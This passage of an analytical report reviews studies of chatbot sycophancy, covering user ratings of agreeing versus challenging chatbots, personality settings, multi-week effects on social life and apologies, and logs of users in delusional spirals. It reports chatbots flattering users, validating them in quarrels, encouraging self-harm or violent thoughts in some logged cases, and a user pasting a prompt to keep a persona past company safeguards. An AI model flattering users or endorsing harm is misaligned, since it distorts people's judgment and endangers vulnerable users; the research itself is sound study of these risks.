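The objective version also scored 0.52 points lower than the baseline on trust. These differences are large for a five-point scale. Respect ratings averaged 3.66 for the objective version and 4.47 for the hard sycophantic one.

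Adding sycophancy to the baseline produced no detectable gain. With groups this small, the researchers could have missed a gain of about a quarter of a point, but the estimated effects on satisfaction lean negative. This agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that ordinary chatbots already flatter people about as much as they want.

People gave good marks to a chatbot that was right 9% of the time on factual questions under pressure, but it would be unfair to judge their ratings by that figure because they never asked such questions. They discussed proposals on which reasonable people differ, where a chatbot that pushes back isn't correcting anything. The objective version may have seemed argumentative to them.

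Alternatively, people may have marked the objective version down because it gave them strong counterarguments. In 13.9% of conversations with it, people came away less confident in their opinion, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. The estimate is imprecise, however, and the overall test for differences between the four versions was borderline after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

The researchers admit that their instructions mixed agreement with tone, so the low marks could be for disagreeing or for sounding curt. If people dislike curtness, a company can make a frank default warmer, like the complimentary but balanced chatbot that did well in Sun and Wang's experiment. If they dislike disagreement, a warmer tone will recover only some of the lost approval.

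The Oxford vote is evidence that disagreement matters apart from tone, because the three chatbots had identical instructions on tone and the agreeing one still won. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found something similar, in that a neutral, machine-like tone did not weaken the influence of a sycophantic reply.

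In a second experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested whether frankness produces better work. Another 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour, then revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline. An automated grader found no difference in the quality of the finished emails. A company that made its default blunter would therefore lose approval at once, and its users' work on easy tasks like these might not improve.

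### Moderate expressiveness and the appeal of similarity

People also have views on how much personality a chatbot should show, apart from whether it agrees with them. Hasibur Rahman and Smit Desai of Northeastern University studied this in an experiment presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. According to Infobae, 150 people spent ten minutes planning a trip to New York with a version of ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with low, medium or high levels of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

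When asked about cultural activities in Manhattan, the low version listed a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art. The medium version added some context and a measured invitation to go further, and the high version was full of exclamations. People rated the medium version above the low one on all six of the study's measures, which included trust, enjoyment and willingness to adopt it. They rated it above the high version only on likeability and perceived intelligence. Desai attributed the high version's lower ratings to people seeing a machine trying too hard to be human.

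These three levels resemble the Less, Default and More settings for ChatGPT's characteristics, and the result suggests that most people would be happy in the middle. However, a product's default may not match the researchers' middle level. Desai said his team also examined several popular models, including a version of ChatGPT and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that many were highly expressive by default. Those models are now old, but if a current default were still that expressive, the tone people in this study liked best would be closer to Less.

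The study varied all five traits together, so people who disliked the high version may have disliked its agreeableness or its exclamation marks. Planning a holiday also gives a chatbot few chances to correct users' mistakes. The study is therefore evidence about style, and only indirect evidence about flattery.

The study also found that participants who shared traits with their chatbot, according to personality tests they had taken beforehand, tended to enjoy it more, trust it more and find it more intelligent. If people like chatbots that resemble them, no single tone can suit everybody, which is a reason to offer a menu. The middle version would then win on average because it is closest to most people, even if many of them would be happier with something else.

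Similarity may be a poor guide to what is good for a user, though. An impulsive, excitable person planning to resign on Friday might well get on best with a chatbot that has the same traits, and trust it.

Rahman and Desai have published the tool they used to set the traits, along with a website where anyone can build a chatbot by adjusting all five. In the experiment, though, the researchers chose the levels. Ratings of those versions are weaker evidence about a settings page than a record of the levels people choose for themselves. It would be especially useful to see whether the same person chooses more agreeableness when discussing a divorce than when booking a hotel, since ChatGPT applies one choice of style to every chat.

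### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they compared, on which subject, and whether people rated a chatbot or chose one.

| Study | Subject | Options | How people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A personal problem | Agreeing, neutral, challenging | Tried all three and picked one | Agreeing wins |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decisions, many involving money | Ordinary, more sycophantic | Rated each conversation, then chose the same or a different chatbot | Ordinary wins |
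| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Policy proposals | Objective, ordinary, two sycophantic | Rated the one they got | Objective loses and the rest tie |
| Rahman and Desai | A trip to New York | Low, medium, high expressiveness | Rated the one they got | Medium wins |

The agreeing chatbot won only when the ordinary one was not an option. This pattern is consistent with a single account of people's tastes, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. In the example, the chatbots sit on a line from 0 (disputes everything) to 10 (agrees with everything), with the challenging one at 1, the neutral one at 3, the ordinary one at 5 and the agreeing one at 6. People's ideal points are spread evenly along the line, and each person chooses the chatbot nearest their own.

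| Chatbot | Position | Share without the ordinary one | Share with it | Average distance from people's ideals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging | 1 | 20% | 20% | 4.1 |
| Neutral | 3 | 25% | 20% | 2.9 |
| Ordinary | 5 | Not offered | 15% | 2.5 |
| Agreeing | 6 | 55% | 45% | 2.6 |

If the ordinary chatbot isn't available, the agreeing one gets 55% of the votes, as it did in the Oxford experiment. If people rate the chatbots instead, the ordinary one scores slightly higher than the agreeing one because it is closer to people's ideals on average, and the challenging one scores poorly. The same group of people could therefore produce all of these results.

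In this example, the ordinary chatbot has the highest average rating but gets the fewest votes. Everyone who wants more agreement than it offers picks the agreeing chatbot, including people who want far more agreement than that chatbot offers. Average ratings are therefore a poor guide to how many people want more agreement than the ordinary chatbot offers.

The even spread of ideals is an assumption, and none of the four studies measured the actual spread. If most people's ideals were close to 5, the ordinary chatbot would get most of the votes, and the agreeing one would get few beyond those of a small group of enthusiasts.

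The subject of a conversation probably also affects how much flattery people prefer. Someone estimating a tax bill gains from hearing the counterargument, while someone describing a quarrel with a sister may mostly want company. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations in which sycophantic replies occurred most often in relationship advice. If that pattern holds, flattery is most common on the subjects where people seem most willing to choose it. Neither experiment can confirm the role of subject by itself, because one used only personal problems and the other used hardly any. Giving the same people both a tax question and a family quarrel would test this directly.

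Choices and ratings also measure different things. A choice shows which option a person likes better, but not by how much. If 55 people in 100 slightly prefer the agreeing chatbot and 45 strongly dislike it, most people choose it, but its average rating is lower. Companies collect choices through personality menus and ratings through thumbs-up clicks and satisfaction scores, so a preset can attract many users even when the same behaviour would be unpopular as a default.

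### How large the groups might be

Based on the Oxford vote, an estimated 50% to 59% of people would pick a validating chatbot if they had to choose one while discussing a personal problem. At least 17% would pick one that challenges them, which is a substantial group for an option like Copilot's Real Talk. That figure is the lower of the two remaining shares minus its margin of error.

These shares apply only to people who make a choice. If 10% of users choose, as in the earlier worked example, the Oxford vote would put 5.5% of all users on the validating option and between 2% and 2.5% on the challenging one.

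But the people who open a settings page are mostly those whom the default doesn't suit, so the default affects which options they choose. Suppose people start with the ordinary chatbot, at 5 on the line, and switch only if another option is at least two steps closer to their ideal. The agreeing chatbot, at 6, is never more than one step closer, so nobody moves to it. Thirty per cent move the other way, 20% to the challenging chatbot and 10% to the neutral one.

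Now suppose the company replaces the ordinary default with the neutral chatbot, at 3. Everyone whose ideal is 5.5 or higher is now at least two steps closer to the agreeing chatbot than to the default, so 45% of users switch to it, while only 10% switch to the challenging one. The exact shares depend on the invented positions and on how much trouble people will take to switch. A share near 45% is hard to believe for a real settings page, given how few people used GPT‑4o. The direction is more dependable, because more people have a reason to seek out flattery the further a company moves its default away from it.

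The worked example kept uptake at 10% when the company made its default more candid, so it probably overstated containment, since more users might switch to the validating option. The protests after GPT‑5 replaced GPT‑4o are a rough real-world case, although users had many other complaints. A company could limit this switching by keeping its validating option only slightly more agreeable than its default. In the example, with the default at 3 and the friendliest option at 4.5, nobody would gain enough to bother switching. Users who wanted much more agreement would then have to write their own instructions or go to another company.

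## What repeated use of an agreeing chatbot does, and to whom

The three-way vote recorded first impressions. But the entrenchment argument also depends on an agreeing chatbot changing people over months of use, perhaps by distorting their judgment, competing with their friends or making them want more agreement. Researchers have tested parts of this in three- and four-week experiments.

The vote was the last of five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues. In the third, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either an agreeing or a neutral chatbot, then predicted how a conversation about it with a friend, relative or partner would go. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). The statistic d is the difference between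 the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

People made these predictions minutes after a chat, so the study doesn't show whether anyone later put off calling a family member. The fourth study tested for effects on people's actual social lives.

### Three weeks with an agreeing chatbot

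Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeing chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. The sample matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. People in the chatbot groups were assigned four conversations a week for three weeks, and 84% completed all 12. They chose from 16 topics that the researchers had written about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

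The table compares the agreeing chatbot with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Effect of the agreeing chatbot | Size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask AI for advice instead of someone close | The gap in favour of people narrowed by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social life | 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable change | 0.03 |
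| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable change | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable change | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable change | 0.06 |

The two effects that appeared are small. The drop in satisfaction is as large as if 19 people in 100 had answered one point lower and everyone else had answered the same. A randomly chosen person from the group with the agreeing chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the chatbot made no difference.

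The drop in satisfaction also needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much, because the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Of the four main outcomes they had named in advance, only advice-seeking changed.

The researchers think the agreeing chatbot changed what people compared their friends with. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the agreeing group the gap was only 0.13 points, and the researchers estimate that this narrowing accounts for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But they randomly assigned only the chatbots, so something else could have affected both how understood people felt and how satisfied they were. For example, someone whose friends had let them down that week might feel less satisfied and, for the same reason, relatively well understood by a chatbot.

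A few design features affect how far the result applies to a validating preset. The topics gave flattery more chances to do damage than a typical week of chatting would. The neutral chatbot was also more neutral than most products, so moving from an ordinary default to a warm preset is probably a smaller change than the one tested. But the effect could be larger in real use, because real chatbots remember their users and people may use them for years. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted without any reported sign of escalation, but three weeks is too short to rule escalation out.

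For the average user, the result suggests that letting people choose a personality contains flattery more than it entrenches it. In the earlier worked example, 5.5% of users choose an agreeing option. If the default and that option match the study's neutral and agreeing chatbots, offering the option lowers average satisfaction across all users by about 0.01 points. An agreeing default would lower it by 0.19 points.

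### Quarrels and apologies

Agreement might do more harm when the user is partly to blame for a quarrel. The journal version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real past conflict with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight turns.

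After the live conversations, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the experiments with imagined disputes, where willingness to repair was 21% and 28% lower. When participants in those experiments wrote a message to the other person, half of those who had read approving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read disapproving ones.

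The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Participants trusted replies more when they believed a human had written them, but telling them so made no difference to how far the replies swayed them. So people can be sceptical of a chatbot and still be influenced by its approval. Labelling a reply as AI-written doesn't protect them, and it is unclear whether a label saying that a preset tends to take their side would.

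The size of these effects depends heavily on the comparison. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of approval and disapproval. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and say that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

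Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot when they tested something similar with another 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the agreeing chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two papers measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. But some of the apparent drop in willingness to apologise may have arisen because the disapproving chatbot made people more willing.

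That extra willingness isn't always good. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had at least judged the user to be at fault, but nobody established who was to blame in the real ones. A chatbot that condemned someone who had done nothing wrong would serve them badly.

The result is still relevant to defaults, because the approving chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. If a company made its default more critical, its users might apologise more, though the evidence in the previous section suggests they would also rate it lower.

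The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to higher trust and a stronger intention to return after one exchange. This is weak evidence about whether users keep using a chatbot for months.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on whether users stay. The study varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend, through humour, expressions of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user, but not how often it agreed with people. It therefore tested something close to warmth, or to Grok's companions, and bears on flattery only as far as warmth and flattery go together.

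One study controlled a chatbot's friendliness precisely with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the internal activity of Meta's Llama‑3.1‑70B while it wrote. Multiplying the vector by a positive number makes the model friendlier, and multiplying it by a negative number makes it more distant. The study used five versions, with multipliers from −1 to 1, where 0 left the model unaltered. In total, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

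On the first day, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had warmed to the distant versions. Participants' sadness when conversations ended grew from week to week, and faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. After the month, those who had used the friendlier versions were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship, but a single conversation had no such effect.

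Psychologists call this a separation of "liking" from "wanting", and they associate it with habits such as gambling. The market models described earlier did not allow for changes in taste, but here using a friendlier chatbot for a month slightly increased people's taste for one.

People's behaviour is less clear evidence than their answers. At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of this were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. But averaged across versions, people were no more likely to say goodbye to friendly chatbots than to distant ones.

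Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at the moderately friendly setting, 0.5, and people reacted worse to the friendliest version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and put the median 2025 model at 0.28. If a product's default is near that score, a user who asks for slightly more warmth may be moving towards the level that creates the most attachment, while one who turns everything up might go past it and lose interest. Whether this applies to ChatGPT is a guess, because nobody has placed its Less, Default and More settings on the scale.

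The friendly versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month. Participants who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). The researchers interpret this as a missed benefit more than a direct harm, because a non-randomised comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the political discussions improved people's mood. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no effect on emotional well-being, and they cite earlier work with similar findings, including a 2025 study by Phang and colleagues, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

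Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants showed signs of developing dependency, but their comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative. They sorted people into four groups by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell over the month. The 23% came to like it less while wanting it more. Because the four groups include everyone, even random drift in people's answers would put a good many in this one. One extra person fell into the group for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a distant one, as would happen if the share rose from 21% to a little over 25%. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one for every 11.

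### Two ways for harm to fall on vulnerable users

These are averages over ordinary adults, and they could hide a greater risk to vulnerable people. A validating option could harm vulnerable people more than others, or vulnerable people could choose it more often. Each possibility needs its own evidence, and if both are true, their effects multiply.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 50,000 of them are vulnerable. Of the other 950,000, 5% choose a validating option, and 1% of those come to serious harm, which is 475 people. The table shows how many vulnerable people would come to serious harm under different assumptions. All the numbers are invented.

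| | Same risk as other users (1%) | Ten times the risk (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose the option as often as others (5%)** | 25 | 250 |
| **Choose it ten times as often (50%)** | 250 | 2,500 |

If only one of the two possibilities is true, vulnerable people, who make up 5% of users, suffer about a third of the harm. If both are true, they suffer 84% of it. If the first is true, a company could make the validating option safer for people in distress, as OpenAI tried to do by routing sensitive chats to another model. If the second is true, the company would have a reason to change the options it offers or what it tells people about them.

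### Does agreement harm vulnerable people more?

In the experiments, the effects mostly don't seem to depend on who the user is. Ibrahim and colleagues planned in advance to test whether some people reacted more strongly than others. In the three-week study, people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice did not respond differently on any of the main outcomes. The researchers conclude that sycophancy can affect "even the median user".

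This is useful evidence against the idea that only lonely people are susceptible, but the tests the paper describes for the three-week study cover its main outcomes, which don't include satisfaction with social life. With about 340 people in each group, the tests could also have missed a sizeable difference between lonelier and less lonely people. If the effect on advice-seeking had been 0.30 in the lonelier half and 0.08 in the other half, which averages to the published 0.19, a study of this size would have missed the difference more than half the time.

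Such a sample could also easily miss the people at greatest risk. If one user in a thousand were prone to a severe reaction (again an invented figure), there would be about a 70% chance that the agreeing group included no such users.

Two of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found stronger effects among people who trusted the source, though these people aren't vulnerable in the usual sense. In one, those with more positive attitudes to AI became more convinced that they were in the right. In the other, participants who thought the adviser was objective were swayed more, both in how right they thought they were and in how willing they were to repair the relationship. The earlier preprint had reported no trait that changed the effects.

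*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found a similar divide among 199 people answering factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could look anything up, but some always checked and some never did, depending mostly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots. People with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than people with a neutral one. For the user with $12,000 in savings, a habit of accepting whatever the chatbot says might be a bigger risk than loneliness.

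### The severe cases

The worst outcomes don't show up in three-week trials of ordinary adults, so researchers have to study people who have already been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the complete chat logs of 19 such people, 391,562 messages in total, obtained either directly or through a support group, the Human Line Project. Some participants believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and some believed the chatbot was conscious. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

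The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and used a language model to label the logs. It labeled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. Over a third of the chatbots' messages told users that they or their ideas were highly significant, for example that a remark was the kind that becomes valuable intellectual property. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

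The chatbots also responded inconsistently to suicidal and violent messages. Two of the researchers hand-checked every message the model labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%. They encouraged the user's violent thoughts in about a third of cases.

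These logs show what severe cases look like, but not how far sycophancy caused them. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of people who chatted as much and came to no harm, and they don't claim that their sample is representative. A chatbot that flatters everyone will also flatter people who become deluded, whether or not the flattery contributed to their delusions. Romantic messages may be a sign that someone is already absorbed and would have kept talking anyway.

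The experiments do have a plausible link to AI-associated delusions, however. In the three-week study, only the feeling of being understood kept growing over the sessions. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms in these delusions, suggests that this feeling may lead people to stop questioning a chatbot, whatever it is validating. Most people might just ask for advice a little more often, but the effect could be much worse for someone who has begun to believe that strangers are watching them. Whether the feeling grows with use is uncertain, though, because Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed.

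A study that finds small, evenly spread average effects can be accurate, and so can reports of rare disasters. Vulnerable people may be no easier than others to persuade to ask a chatbot for advice, but still have far more to lose when it agrees with them. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, similarly separates the emotional reliance observed among some heavy users from the harms that people infer from companies' incentives, which it treats as hypotheses to test.

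### Do vulnerable people choose the validating option?

The evidence on the second question is only indirect. The closest comes from the same 19 people, several of whom went to great lengths to keep a particular chatbot personality. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its character despite the company's safeguards, then pasted that message, in effect a preset, into one conversation after another, revising it along the way. Others developed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next.

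But these people were probably trying to keep a tone they had started with. Moore and colleagues identified GPT‑4o as the model in 81% of the chats, although they could not identify the model for nine of the participants. GPT‑4o was ChatGPT's default until August 2025, so some of these conversations may well have begun without any choice of tone. If so, the default drew these people in, and choice helped them to stay. A more candid default would protect new users from being drawn in this way, but a menu with a validating option would make it easier to stay.

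Surveys show who uses chatbots for company, but these may not be the people who pick a validating tone. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. They tended to be younger and to be heavy users of AI in general. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but say the direction is unclear. Confiding in a chatbot may make people anxious, or anxious people may be more likely to confide in one, which would be a sign of self-selection.

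The vote among three chatbots was the closest Ibrahim and colleagues came to letting users choose a personality, but their planned analyses of it cover the order of the chatbots, how people ranked them and why they chose. They tested for differences between people in their other studies, where nobody could choose a chatbot.

The largest analysis of real conversations is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). In a million conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the 38,000, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

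People can get agreement without a preset by asking for it in the conversation. Users objected to Claude's view in 21% of relationship conversations, versus an average of 15% in the other areas. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations where users objected and 9% of those where they didn't. Part of that gap may come from the measure, since the classifier checks whether Claude holds its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that check only if someone challenges it.

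The people who most want to hear that their partner is at fault are likely to be the ones who argue until the chatbot agrees, which is a kind of self-selection. But Anthropic didn't measure whether they were lonely, depressed or otherwise at risk, and its analysis doesn't cover users choosing a chatbot's tone. The transcripts can't show what people did afterwards, though 22% mentioned having looked for support elsewhere.

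Anthropic responded by changing the model for everyone. It trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship conversations in which users push back, then tested it by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The company doesn't credit the training with all of the improvement, because the two models also differed in other ways.

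None of these studies compares the tones that vulnerable people choose with those that others choose. OpenAI is in a good position to do this. According to Moore and colleagues, the company already estimates how many of its users show signs of problems such as suicidal intent, and it presumably records which preset and warmth setting each account uses. It could publish the shares of users with and without such signs who have chosen Friendly or set warmth to More.

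The comparison would need care, because automated labels make mistakes. When Moore and colleagues checked the messages their model had labelled as violent, they rejected 38% of the labels. Suppose 20% of people in real distress choose Friendly, compared with 5% of everyone else. If 38% of the people OpenAI identified as distressed were not, about 14% of that group would have chosen Friendly, which would understate the difference. OpenAI would also need to check when people switched. If people switch to a warmer setting in the weeks after they first show signs of distress, they are choosing validation when they are vulnerable. If they had switched months before, the setting might have contributed to the distress or had nothing to do with it.
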